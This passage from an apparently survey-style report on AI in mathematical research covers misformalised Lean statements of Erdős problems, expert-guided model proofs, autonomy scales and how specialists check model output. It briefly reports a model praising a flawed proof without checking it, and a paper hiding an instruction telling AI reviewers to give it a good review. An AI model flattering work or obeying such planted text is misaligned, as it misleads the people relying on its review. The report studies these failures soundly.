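Both mean that for every finite Sidon set A there are a set B and a number v such that B contains A and is a perfect difference set modulo v, but only one requires v to be nonzero. Mathematicians would normally assume that a modulus is positive, but Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and the integers modulo zero are the ordinary integers. If v is zero, B can be infinite, and every nonzero integer must occur exactly once as a difference of two elements of B.

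Such a B is easy to build. No two members of the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} differ by 8, so adding 100 and 108 supplies that difference without repeating any other. The next missing difference is 10, which another distant pair can supply, and so on forever. The unfaithful statement is therefore true and the faithful one is false, and Lean would accept a correct proof of the first or a correct disproof of the second. Alexeev had tried and failed to formalise the infinite construction. After he mentioned this on the forum, Mehta posted a Lean proof of it within hours.

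Alexeev and Mixon explain that the version of the theorem's statement in DeepMind's library was wrong. One early reader on the forum reassured others that the two couldn't have proved the wrong theorem, because the statement was already in that library. Minutes later, another reader quoted Alexeev and Mixon's explanation.

Tao argued in Xu's thread that any AI-assisted paper should list the risks of relying on AI tools and explain how its authors dealt with them. By that standard this was a responsible use of a model, although Tao wanted the abstract to be more explicit about the risks. The authors used Lean to check ChatGPT's proof, which could have been false. Because the formal statement could also have been wrong, they read it carefully and printed it in the paper. They also proved some elementary facts from the same definitions, such as that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set.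 These proofs would probably have exposed a badly wrong definition. Finally, they listed the axioms the proof relied on. Tao has warned elsewhere that extra axioms can make a Lean proof worthless, and that errors in the formal statement are a particular risk when an AI also wrote the statement.

Alexeev has since encountered many misformalisations, more than he expected, and he gives examples of several kinds in *Formalization of Erdős problems*. In problem 480, someone typed m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. In problem 56, the conjecture left a condition unstated. The known counterexample has a parameter equal to 212, but Aristotle, a Lean prover made by the company Harmonic, found a trivial one with parameters as small as 2.

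The trouble with problem 124 probably began when Erdős restated an earlier conjecture with different conditions, perhaps without noticing that this made it easy. Aristotle solved the restated version overnight, but the earlier conjecture appears to still be open. In the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy".

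A prover found or exploited the mistake in each of these problems. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement, though the statement can still be wrong when the proof is hard.

### Problem 741 and the meaning of "density"

Sometimes the prose to be translated is ambiguous. In Problem 741, A is a set of whole numbers whose sumset, A + A, has positive density. The question is whether A can always be split into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density.

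Density describes the fraction of the numbers up to N that belong to a set, as N grows. For the even numbers, this fraction approaches 1/2. For the numbers whose first digit is 1, it is about 5/9 at N = 1,999, falls to 1/9 by N = 9,999, and keeps rising and falling between these values. This set has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9, but no exact density. Reading "positive density" as exact density therefore strengthens both the assumption about A + A and the conclusion about the two smaller sumsets, which changes the question rather than just making it stricter.

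Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent disproved the statement of problem 741, which used exact density, and then proved a version that used upper density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the lower-density version is still open. The answer to Erdős's question therefore depends on which kind of density he meant.

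Lean checked the agent's proofs but couldn't establish which question Erdős intended. The change to upper density came after the agent had answered the exact version. This doesn't show that anyone chose the reading to suit the agent, but anyone who claims that AI solved problem 741 should state which reading it solved and the order of events, because having several readings gives the AI several chances to succeed.

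The second part of the problem shows that errors can also arise when formal statements are translated back into prose. The task is to find a set A whose members, taken at most two at a time, add up to every number, and which cannot be split into A₁ and A₂ so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have bounded gaps. The Lean theorem in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* matches this. Tsoukalas and colleagues reverse the second condition in a summary table, writing that both sumsets have bounded gaps for every split. That is impossible, because A₁ could be a single number, and A₁ + A₁ would then be one too.

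When the person who posed a problem is alive, researchers can ask what they meant. The same agent solved a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions with certain functions taking real values, but Green explained that he had meant complex values. A numerical search then found a possible counterexample to the intended version, the team formalised it, and the agent proved that it worked.

### How often the formal statement is right

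Models have made translating proofs into formal language much faster. Bloom and Mehta took from January to July 2022 to formalise Bloom's solution to one Erdős problem. By December 2025, Alexeev was waiting only hours for formalisations from Aristotle. In 2026 the *LeanMarathon* harness formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems along the way.

Theorem statements are harder to translate correctly. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness on 143 theorem statements from recent papers in theoretical computer science. One agent writes each statement in Lean, checks that it compiles, and compares it with the original for changes in the assumptions, the conclusion or the order of "for every" and "there exists". It revises the statement until both checks pass.

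| Model in the harness | Statements that compiled | Statements judged faithful | Faithful with Claude Code instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.20% | 57.34% | 40.56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.30% | 61.54% | 29.37% |

With GLM-5.3, these percentages correspond to 139 statements that compiled and 82 that were also faithful. About two in five of the statements Lean accepted (57) therefore failed the review of their meaning. The harness had a higher success rate, about 83%, at proving 248 theorems whose formal statements it was given, but these were different theorems and the two rates aren't directly comparable.

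Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each statement and its definitions kept the meaning of the original theorem. The benchmark's own method is stricter. It searches for proofs of the new statement from a reference statement and of the reference from the new one, which together show that the two are equivalent. Chen and colleagues replaced this method because the search can run out of time even when the translation is correct. Their figures therefore depend on how often GPT-6.1 Sol misjudges a statement, and they come from one demanding field and two open-weight models. They are good evidence that compiling is a poor test of meaning, but weaker evidence of how often the best systems make mistakes.

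Even an exact formal theorem may be narrower than its title suggests. One of the team's showcase problems is to find matrices that detect every nonzero formula of a certain kind over number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The theorem that the harness verified covers characteristic zero, where this never happens, as in the ordinary fractions. Chen and colleagues explain the difference, but a reader who saw only the title and the word "verified" would think Lean had checked the positive-characteristic result.

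Tests can catch some formalisation mistakes automatically. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini formalise 492 conjectures about number sequences, and required their agent to prove that each formal definition gave the right first few terms before it tried the conjecture. This tests the definition of the sequence but not the claim about it, so people also reviewed the 44 conjectures the agent proved. *OEIS Open* (2026), which reuses all 492 as a benchmark without further validation, warns that some are probably misformalised.

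The way a statement is written can also affect whether a model finds a proof. In *MathCoPilot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried several models on two theorems about differential equations. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a verified proof every time it was given a well-formed Lean statement, but it failed when the statement was written for an incompatible version of Lean's software. A failed attempt may therefore be due more to the translation than to the mathematics.

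### Translation that looks like a new solution

A model that searches and translates well can appear to have solved a problem independently. First Proof describes this difficulty, and formalizing the proof in Lean can't resolve it, because a formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from.

For example, the model's proof for Erdős Problem 728 closely follows work by Carl Pomerance. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), which translates Aristotle's Lean version of the proof back into ordinary mathematics, reports that a forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions had found none. Pomerance then published a short note showing that methods from one of his earlier papers also solve the problem. Tao still credits the AI solution as the first to address the question explicitly, partly because the original wording was poor and allowed trivial solutions.

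The most useful evidence in such a case is a comparison with the nearest earlier proof, made by someone who knows that proof well enough to identify the first step in the model's proof that is missing from it. If there is no such step, the model has translated the earlier proof. A complete record of the prompts and the pages the model opened would show whether the earlier proof came from the user or from a search. Running the model again without web access would show whether it needed the search, though it might still reproduce the proof from its training data. Using an unpublished problem keeps the finished answer out of both the search results and the training data, but it doesn't exclude proofs of similar problems.

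An expert can also change a problem so that the known proof breaks at a particular step. Alexeev and Mixon prove that {1, 2, 4, 8} has no extension to a perfect difference set modulo p² + p + 1 when p is prime. Their proof relies on such a set having p + 1 members, an even number. If p can also be a power of a prime, that step fails at p = 8, and so does the theorem, because the first nine powers of two form a perfect difference set modulo 73 that contains all four numbers. A model that understood the proof should notice this exception instead of carrying the old argument across and claiming too much. The original and changed problems are now in print, so a fair test would need a new pair.

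## Proofs and ideas produced under an expert's guidance

One way to test whether a model can produce new mathematics is to ask it for an improvement that people have already found but the model is unlikely to have seen. Sébastien Bubeck tried this with GPT-5 Pro on 20 August 2025, and his account opens the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. The case is unusually easy to assess because it involves one attached paper, one request and one short proof.

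### A larger step size for gradient descent

Gradient descent is a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function f. It starts at a point x₀ and repeatedly moves downhill by the rule xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ). The gradient ∇f is the slope of f at the current point, and the step size η controls how far each move goes. The functions in this case are convex (bowl-shaped), and their slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. For such functions, gradient descent is guaranteed to converge if and only if η is below 2/L.

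The paper that Bubeck chose is about a question that, as far as he and its authors know, nobody had studied before. If we plot the values f(x₀), f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on against the step number and join the points with straight lines, for which step sizes is the curve always convex too? The values keep falling, so the curve is convex if no drop is larger than the one before it.

This can fail even for a simple function. Take L = 1 and a function whose slope is −0.5 everywhere to the left of 0.3 and then rises by 1 per unit of distance. With a step size of 1.8, gradient descent goes from 1.8 to 0 and then to 0.9. The function's value falls by 0.225 on the first step and by 0.27 on the second, so the curve of values against step number isn't convex.

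The first version of the paper proved that the curve is convex for every step size η up to 1/L and showed that convexity can fail above 1.75/L. The second version proved convexity for every η up to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the condition on the step size without adding assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, it returned a proof for η up to 1.5/L.

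The proof compares two successive drops. Let gₖ be the gradient at xₖ, let Δₖ = gₖ₊₁ − gₖ be the change in the gradient, and let Dₖ = f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₊₁) be the drop. Standard inequalities give a lower bound on one drop and an upper bound on the next, with ⟨ , ⟩ standing for the dot product:

- Dₖ ≥ η⟨gₖ₊₁, gₖ⟩ + ‖Δₖ‖²/(2L)
- Dₖ₊₁ ≤ η‖gₖ₊₁‖²

Subtracting the second line from the first and writing gₖ₊₁ as gₖ + Δₖ gives:

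- Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ −η⟨gₖ, Δₖ⟩ + (1/(2L) − η)‖Δₖ‖²

By another standard inequality, known as cocoercivity, the term −η⟨gₖ, Δₖ⟩ is at least ‖Δₖ‖²/L. This leaves:

- Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)‖Δₖ‖²

The right-hand side can't be negative if η is at most 3/(2L), so no drop is larger than the one before it.

Every step of the proof uses a textbook inequality. Bubeck checked the proof and describes it as a more canonical variant of the one in the first version. The human proof of the best bound needs a clever weighting of several inequalities so that certain terms cancel, and GPT-5 Pro did not find it.

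To guard against contamination, Bubeck picked a paper too recent to be in GPT-5's training data, on a question he believed was also absent from that data. The paper's second version was online, so he read the model's reasoning to make sure it hadn't searched the web. The model's proof is quite different from the one in the second version and reaches a weaker bound, which would be odd if the model had copied it. This is good evidence that the model worked out the argument itself.

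Bubeck made a small contribution himself. He knew that a better bound followed from the same assumptions, so he was asking the model for a result he knew existed. A mathematician who had only the first version would have seen the gap between 1/L and 1.75/L without knowing which value was right. However, this was Bubeck's first experiment of the kind and he tried no other paper, so he didn't pick the success from a series of failures.

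Bubeck estimates that some experts could have found the improvement in hours and that most would have needed a few days. OpenAI's internal models, which could reason for a few hours, reached 1.75/L when given only the question and not the first version of the paper. He gives no details of those runs and doesn't say whether he checked them for web searches. If the models didn't look the answer up, then OpenAI's models in 2025 could do better than the 1.5/L that one of them reached in a 17-minute run.

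### An easier problem first

Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro more help. He had recently found the symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole, in the case where the waves do not change over time or around the axis of rotation. A symmetry of an equation is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution. These symmetries help explain why, in general relativity, a steady tidal pull does not deform a black hole.

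Lupsasca first asked for the symmetries directly. After about five minutes, GPT-5 Pro wrongly answered that there were none apart from trivial rescalings. He opened a new conversation and asked about the same equation in flat space, with no black hole. The model found all the symmetries of this easier equation in ten minutes. He then repeated his original question in the same conversation, and after 18 minutes the model gave the correct answer.

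Lupsasca concludes that "scaffolding mattered". This is plausible, because the easier flat-space problem contains most of the answer. Let M be the black hole's mass, a its spin parameter, r the distance coordinate, x the cosine of the angle from the axis, and Δ = r² − 2Mr + a². Substituting ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x turns the black hole equation into exactly the flat-space equation, so the two equations have the same symmetries, written in different coordinates. Lupsasca mentions a change of coordinates as one way the model may have got from the flat-space symmetries to those of the black hole equation.

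But one failure and one success cannot show that the warm-up made the difference. If the warm-up had no effect and exactly one of the two runs succeeded, the success would come in the run with the warm-up half the time, as it did for Lupsasca. With three runs of each kind and exactly three successes, all three successes would come in the runs with the warm-up only one time in 20. The successful run also lasted more than three times as long as the failed one. Bubeck and colleagues warn that results may depend on fine details of the prompts and can be hard to reproduce.

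Two people can also get different results from the same model. In *Even more on AI and math* (2026), a computer scientist describes giving ChatGPT 5.5 Pro two problems that had been open since at least 2015. The model made some progress but solved neither. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, later sent the author a solution to the first problem, which he had obtained from the same model. The author mentions O'Donnell's prompting skills, but luck would explain the difference just as well.

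Lupsasca's knowledge of the answer probably mattered most right after the first attempt. A physicist who didn't know that the symmetries existed could easily have accepted the model's statement that there were none, and stopped. Even without knowing the answer, a physicist might try flat space first, since it is a common simplification.

### What a joint success implies

When an expert and a model solve a problem together, their success doesn't show how much of the work, if any, the model could have done alone. The expert's hint may have been essential, or the model might have solved the problem without it.

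Let p(h) be the probability that a model solves a certain problem when an expert gives it help h, and let p(0) be the probability that it solves the problem without help. One success with that help shows that p(h) is greater than zero, but p(0) could still be zero or as large as p(h).

Help can make a model less likely to succeed, so p(0) can be larger than p(h). Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made less progress when they told it, truthfully, that a problem was unsolved. In Bubeck's case, the models that got the better bound were given less information than GPT-5 Pro, although they also had more time.

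When an expert and a model succeed together, the result can support the narrower claim that the model produced a particular lemma, given everything earlier in the conversation. This claim is only as reliable as the record of the conversation, and published cases differ widely in what people added and when.

### Experts who set the questions and correct the answers

Timothy Gowers used GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro as fast assistants on problems he already had ideas about. By November 2025, no model had made what he considered a decisive contribution to his work. In one project he needed a compact set of functions, meaning a set in which every infinite sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. He asked GPT-5 about the functions that lie below a certain bell curve and whose Fourier transforms, which describe them by their frequencies, also lie below it. It proved in 22 seconds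 that these functions form a compact set, using a lemma Gowers had never heard of. He thinks this saved him one to three hours.

People then had to correct the question twice and the model's answer once. One of Gowers's research students pointed out that the only such functions for the bell curve Gowers had specified are multiples of the curve itself, so the theorem was useless. Gowers asked again with a wider curve. GPT-5 replied that the set was no longer compact and offered the Hermite functions, a standard sequence, as a counterexample.

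Gowers believed this until he was writing the episode up, when he noticed that all the functions have to lie below a single bell curve. The Hermite functions don't, because the integral of x² times the square of the n-th one is n + 1/2, which grows without limit, and a shared bell curve would keep it bounded. When he asked, GPT-5 Pro gave this calculation and then an argument that the set was compact after all. His collaborators later noticed that the operation he was studying might take functions out of the set, in which case even compactness would not be enough.

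In another project, Gowers proposed ways to build networks that look random but contain no large group of mutually linked points. GPT-5 Pro quickly explained how to tell his first two constructions from random networks. For example, the table of links in the first one has far fewer independent rows than a random network's. Its answers to his more open-ended questions were unhelpful.

Gowers compares a language model's role with his own as a PhD supervisor. He asks to be a coauthor if he has struggled with the problem and found something that took more than his standard expertise, but not if a helpful idea comes more naturally to him than to the student. In November 2025 he thought that models could fill the role of a knowledgeable supervisor, but that their contributions did not yet merit authorship under this rule.

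Six months later he wrote *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, about the sumset construction that the model based on Nathanson's argument. This time he gave "no serious mathematical input". *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) quotes his verdict that the result would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He asked the questions both times, so most of the change probably came from the model.

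Tan Bui-Thanh, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, guided his models much more closely. *The AI Research Assistant* describes his work on Hermite quadrature, which estimates an integral from the values of a function and its first n − 1 derivatives at the two endpoints. The classical error formula requires the function to have 2n derivatives. Bui-Thanh suspected that repeated integration by parts would give a formula that requires only n, and two students spent about ten weeks proving this for n = 2 and n = 3. He then used Claude and ChatGPT to review their draft and extend it to general n.

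The models did most of the algebra and made mistakes throughout. One immediately approved and praised a proof by the students, and examined each step only when Bui-Thanh insisted. A model also discovered that the students' general formula for integration by parts was wrong, but its correction left out some factorials, and Bui-Thanh got the right formula from the other model.

Bui-Thanh later wanted to show that half of a set of 2n equations were redundant. A model gave him a proof that assumed the symmetry in question, then another with a similar flaw. He told it which two formulas to combine, and the next proof was correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a similar process with GPT-5. He told the model how he knew an answer was wrong, got a better one, and repeated this a few times.

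The models produced two useful steps with less prompting. Bui-Thanh had tried for some time to find functions that would isolate the equations one by one, and a model constructed them, though he wonders whether the construction was in its training data. A model's output on an error bound for n = 2 also included the observation that a certain weighting function K integrates to zero. Bui-Thanh had not asked about this, but he knew how to use it.

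The error is the integral of K times the second derivative f″, so subtracting a constant from f″ doesn't change the error. For f(x) = x³ between 0 and 1, f″ runs from 0 to 6. Subtracting 3 leaves values between −3 and 3, which halves the bound on the error. The better bound needed both the model's remark and Bui-Thanh's experience, so crediting either alone would be misleading.

### Experts who repair or redirect a proof

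Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, gave much less guidance at the start. He typed a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory, into a harness of cooperating agents. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) built the harness at Google DeepMind and describe it, along with Lackenby's use of it, in *AI co-mathematician*.

A presentation defines a group by listing generators and the relations between them. A presentation is "just finite" if its group is finite but removing any one relation makes the group infinite. For instance, a single generator a with the relation a² = 1 is a just finite presentation. If we add the relation a⁴ = 1, the presentation is no longer just finite, because removing that relation leaves the same finite group. Problem 21.10 asks whether every finite group has a just finite presentation.

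The system set some agents to prove the statement and others to disprove it. One group of agents found a general way to build presentations that aren't "just finite". This doesn't settle the problem, because a group has many presentations. The agents were ready to stop with a sharper conjecture when an agent reviewing their report noticed a method that might prove the original statement. The agents wrote it up, and a reviewing agent found a flaw.

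When Lackenby read the rejected proof, he saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" and realised that he could fill the gap. The system wrote out a complete proof with his correction. He generalised the result, added examples and had the agents review it again, and they found two minor issues. The theorem is now the title of a paper, *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (2026).

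The agents supplied the strategy, and Lackenby repaired the gap. Zheng and colleagues report no run in which the agents kept trying to repair it without him, so nobody knows whether they needed him. Another user found that other AI systems had failed on a prompt that worked with Zheng and colleagues' system, but they caution that it is hard to conclude much from this without repeated attempts and controlled conditions.

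Bolzano is an open-source harness developed largely at Charles University in Prague. It runs several models in parallel as provers and another as a verifier, and people can add instructions between rounds. Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026) report eight results in *Bolzano* and describe the human input to each. On a problem about how opinions settle in a social network, the system worked alone for three rounds and corrected a small error in the question. For another result, researchers simplified a cryptographic protocol and gave the system a proof of an easier case to build on.

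In two of the eight cases, an expert suggested how to approach the proof, which makes them especially useful to compare. The first is about PWPP, a class of problems that reduce to finding two inputs for which a function gives the same output. The question was whether solving several such problems in sequence, each depending on earlier answers, takes you outside the class. Bolzano suggested a problem that should show that it does, but its proof still had flaws after four rounds. The computer scientist Pavel Hubáček told it to keep the problem, abandon its case analysis and show instead that there are very probably "useless" collisions, which don't reveal a solution. Four rounds later it had a mostly complete proof.

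The second case is about games with n players. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a way of choosing everyone's actions at random so that no player gains much by switching to a fixed action. Researchers had asked whether such an equilibrium can always be described approximately by a list of joint actions whose length does not depend on n. Bolzano proved in four rounds that the list must sometimes grow with the logarithm of n. It settled the dependence on n in the first round, after a researcher had pointed out the direction of the proof.

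### An amateur's prompt and the experts who read the proof

For Erdős problem 1196, the experts became involved only after GPT-5.4 Pro had produced its proof. Liam Price gave the model the problem in a single prompt. He told Scientific American that he didn't know what the problem was and was just trying Erdős problems on the AI, as he sometimes does.

The problem is about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The Erdős sum of such a set is the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a. Erdős and two coauthors conjectured that, if every member is larger than x, the sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best earlier bound, by Jared Duker Lichtman, was about 40% too high, according to Heise's *Creative solution*. The model's proof shows that the excess is at most a constant divided by log x.

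The idea is to take a random path down through the whole numbers. From n, the path moves to n/q with probability log p/log n, for each q that divides n and is a power of a prime p. These probabilities add up to 1. From 12, for example, the path goes to 6, 3 or 4 with probabilities of about 28%, 28% and 44%. Each number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so a path can visit at most one member of a primitive set. For a large number a, the chance that a path from far above visits a is roughly 1/(a log a). Over the set, these chances therefore can't add up to much more than 1.

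Price sent the output to Kevin Barreto, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and then shortened it with Tao. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) used the method to prove another 1966 conjecture and a revised form of a third conjecture that specialists had long seen as a master theorem for the area. They also used it to give a short proof of the conjecture that Lichtman had settled in his doctoral thesis. They write that the literature seems to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

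This is better evidence of the model's own ability than the cases in which an expert steered it. Price supplied no mathematics, and the experts helped after the key idea was in the output, so they can't have been its source. The further theorems are a joint product, since people recognised other uses for the idea. It is less clear how much work the original proof needed from Lichtman and Tao. "Quite poor" could mean that the proof was complete but confusing, or that it had gaps which they filled.

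### Scales of autonomy

Several groups have proposed scales for how much people and machines contributed. Google DeepMind rates Aletheia's results on three levels, from H (primarily human) through C to A (essentially autonomous), and scores mathematical significance separately from 0 to 4. Level H includes model contributions that the human authors could have made themselves, and conversations with a model that merely inspired them.

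Other scales have numbered levels. *AutoResearch AI* bases its levels on who controls the workflow, carries out the tasks and validates the results. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematics and machine learning, grades ways of working with an agent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades how much people intervene in the scientific process, and warns that its levels measure neither intelligence nor scientific merit.

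| Scale | Top level | What people still do at the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's scale for Aletheia | A | Pose the problem, correct minor inaccuracies and write the paper |
| *AutoResearch AI* | L4 | In principle nothing, since AI controls, executes and validates the work |
| *The Agentic Researcher* | 4 | Supply the idea and the plan, then review the work and correct its course from time to time |
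| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | 5 | Nothing in the discovery process |

The same level number can therefore mean very different things on different scales. A project at Level 4 on the scale in *The Agentic Researcher* might reach only Level 2 on the scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* if the researcher intervenes repeatedly.

Balko and colleagues use the Aletheia scale to rate their own results, including two for which an expert told the system how to approach the proof. Of these two, they rate the PWPP result C and the result on games A, although A means that no human intervention was essential. Neither result qualifies as "autonomous" under the stricter definition, which rules out any such hint.

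The timing of the help may explain the difference. Hubáček stepped in after a proof had failed, so his suggestion was visibly needed. The suggestion about games came before the successful proof, and there was no failed attempt without it for comparison. Early help therefore looks less essential than late help, even if it contributes just as much. Balko and colleagues acknowledge that the human and AI contributions are hard to separate cleanly.

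A third Bolzano result has the opposite problem. A researcher had already proved that two measures of the efficiency of heaps, a way of storing data, are equivalent. Bolzano found a different proof on its own, along with a stronger statement. The result is rated H, which reflects the theorem's history more than what the system did.

A finer scale helps with some of this. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) separately rate who formulated the problem (F), how the AI took part in solving it (S), who checked the reasoning (A), how rigorous any computations were (N) and who wrote the explanation (T). These ratings would let researchers credit Bolzano for refining a question, as it did when it disproved a conjecture about partitioning sets and proposed a corrected assumption.

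Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits between people and machines, because measuring by hours, pages, proof steps or originality would give different figures. Lackenby's correction, for example, may have been a small part of the finished proof, but the theorem depended on it.

On this scale, the PWPP result and the result on games would probably both get F-0 for a problem that people formulated, S-2 for a harness, and A-1 for a proof that the researchers involved had checked. That is more consistent than C and A. But the opinion problem, on which Bolzano worked without guidance, would get the same three codes, because S-2 covers work done by a harness whether or not anyone steered it between rounds. Tian and Narayanan therefore want authors to describe the human contributions in words as well. Balko and colleagues do this best for PWPP, printing the instruction that changed the proof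 strategy. For the result on games, the paper mentions only "the right research direction", and readers have to look for the instruction itself in the linked transcript.

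## How experts check the output and what they miss

Most of the proofs described so far are considered correct because a specialist read them and found no mistake. The reliability of that check depends on how the specialist read the proof, which published accounts rarely explain.

### How a specialist reads a model's proof

A sensible first step is to compare the theorem the model proved, in prose or in Lean, with the original question. Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to Erdős problems failed this check.

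The specialist then looks for the decisive step. Most lines of a proof are routine, but if people have tried and failed to solve a problem for years, a correct proof must contain a step they did not find. It helps to check where the proof uses each assumption. If the theorem is false without a certain assumption and the proof never uses that assumption, the proof is wrong.

Steps often fail because they claim slightly more than the proof has established. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give an example from a solution to an olympiad problem. One proposition showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition but has members of both signs, so a two-element example is enough to expose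 the mistake.

Small examples can also test a formula. GPT-5 Pro's proof about gradient descent ends with a lower bound on the difference between two successive drops, (3/(2L) − η)‖Δₖ‖². In the earlier example with L = 1 and a step size of 1.8, the gradient goes from 1 to −0.5, so the bound is (1.5 − 1.8) × 1.5², or −0.675. The actual difference is 0.225 − 0.27 = −0.045, which is above the bound. If the model had written 2/L instead of 3/(2L), the bound would have been +0.45 and the example would have refuted it. Such a test takes only a few minutes, though passing it doesn't prove the formula.

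The specialist next has to find each cited theorem in its source and check that the new proof meets the theorem's conditions. Checking that the cited papers exist is also worthwhile. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. An unmet condition is harder to notice than a nonexistent paper, because the reference is real.

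The first minute of a search for earlier work can be the most useful. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* describes a simple search whose first hit was a 2016 paper that OpenAI had not cited. An hour later, OpenAI's own posting had replaced it as the first hit. Experts have good reason to search before reading the proof, because if they find the result in print, they may not need to check the model's version.

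### Why fluent prose makes checking harder

When people write up a proof, the parts they found difficult usually show. There may be an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation or a paragraph that the author has clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls this "natural friction" and values it because it shows readers where to slow down. He illustrates this with a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes Tao wrote when he was much younger. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

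A model's spelling and grammar are close to flawless, and it can present routine and difficult steps as equally easy, so less in the text slows the reader down. Tao adds that models often dwell on trivialities and pass quickly over the newest part of the argument, which is the part a checker needs to find.

For example, one First Proof submission addressed whether there is a certain operation on tropical linear spaces, a kind of geometric object, that reverses which of them contains which. The submission stated the crucial relation in a sentence beginning "Finally" and added that this "is precisely the asserted reversal of containment", but according to the referees it gave no calculation or argument for that relation. A reader who trusts the tone will mistake the step that needed proof for a closing remark.

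In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) describes AI solutions as cryptic, messy and poorly motivated, with elaborate calculations and needless complications. A proof can be badly organised even when its sentences read smoothly, and the combination makes it especially hard to check. Cohn admits that human work often goes through a similar stage, but says that people try hard not to leave it there.

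### What each kind of check guarantees

| Check | What a pass tells the reader | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| One author's reading | Somebody accountable followed the argument and found no gap | Gaps that the author fills in without noticing |
| Independent referees | People who did not produce the proof also found no gap | Errors that all of them overlook, and old results they don't know |
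| A second model | The model found nothing that it judged serious | Errors that similar models tend to miss |
| Recomputation | A particular number or object has the stated property | Anything the computation does not cover |
| Lean | Every step follows, for the formal statement | A statement that doesn't match the question, or a theorem that isn't new |

Lean gives the strongest guarantee in the table because, as Tao puts it, correctness no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence. The other checks vary in strength from case to case.

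Independent referees often disagree about a model's proof. In First Proof's second round, two or three mathematicians refereed each of 39 solutions. Barkallah and colleagues dropped one of the four AI systems because its proofs contained so many errors, then kept only the solutions for which every referee had asked for major revisions or every referee had found the proof essentially flawless. Only 16 of the roughly 30 remaining solutions met that standard. For the others, the referees either disagreed or settled on something in between, so a different referee might well have given a different verdict.

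A second model used as a checker can be swayed by instructions in the text under review, a weakness human referees don't share. Retraction Watch describes a published biomechanics paper that contained an instruction for any AI reviewer to give it a good review, hidden in a figure in tiny type that matched the background. The publisher retracted the paper.

### The seeds of the US elliptic curves

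Recomputation can settle a question completely when the answer is a specific object that nobody could find by luck. An example is the origin of the elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000 for digital signatures. Each curve came with a "seed", a string of 20 bytes, which a scrambling function called SHA-1 turns into part of the curve's equation. This is meant to stop anyone from choosing the equation freely, but someone could still have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness.

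The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by scrambling a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the original text.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) explains that the seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator started from the current time in 1997 and 1998, and not from a text. The procedure took the generator's output one byte at a time, tried each run of 20 bytes as a seed, and rejected those that gave an unsuitable curve. Valsorda wrote his own version in Go to verify the claim.

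This check is decisive because there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The two years contain about 63 million seconds, and even with a thousand candidate seeds for every second, the chance of matching a given published seed by accident would be less than one in 10³⁷. Anyone who can run the program can repeat the check without trusting Anthropic or knowing how Claude found the answer.

The procedure also rejected curves whose order (number of points) had too many binary digits, a rule the standard doesn't mention. Even with this rule, the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing half, but its absence doesn't cast doubt on where the published seeds came from.

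Reproducing the answer also doesn't show who found it. Anthropic credits Claude in its headline, while Valsorda names ten people at Anthropic as having solved the riddle. Most theorems can't be checked this way, because they cover infinitely many cases and a computer can try only some of them.

### Automatic checkers and First Proof's referees

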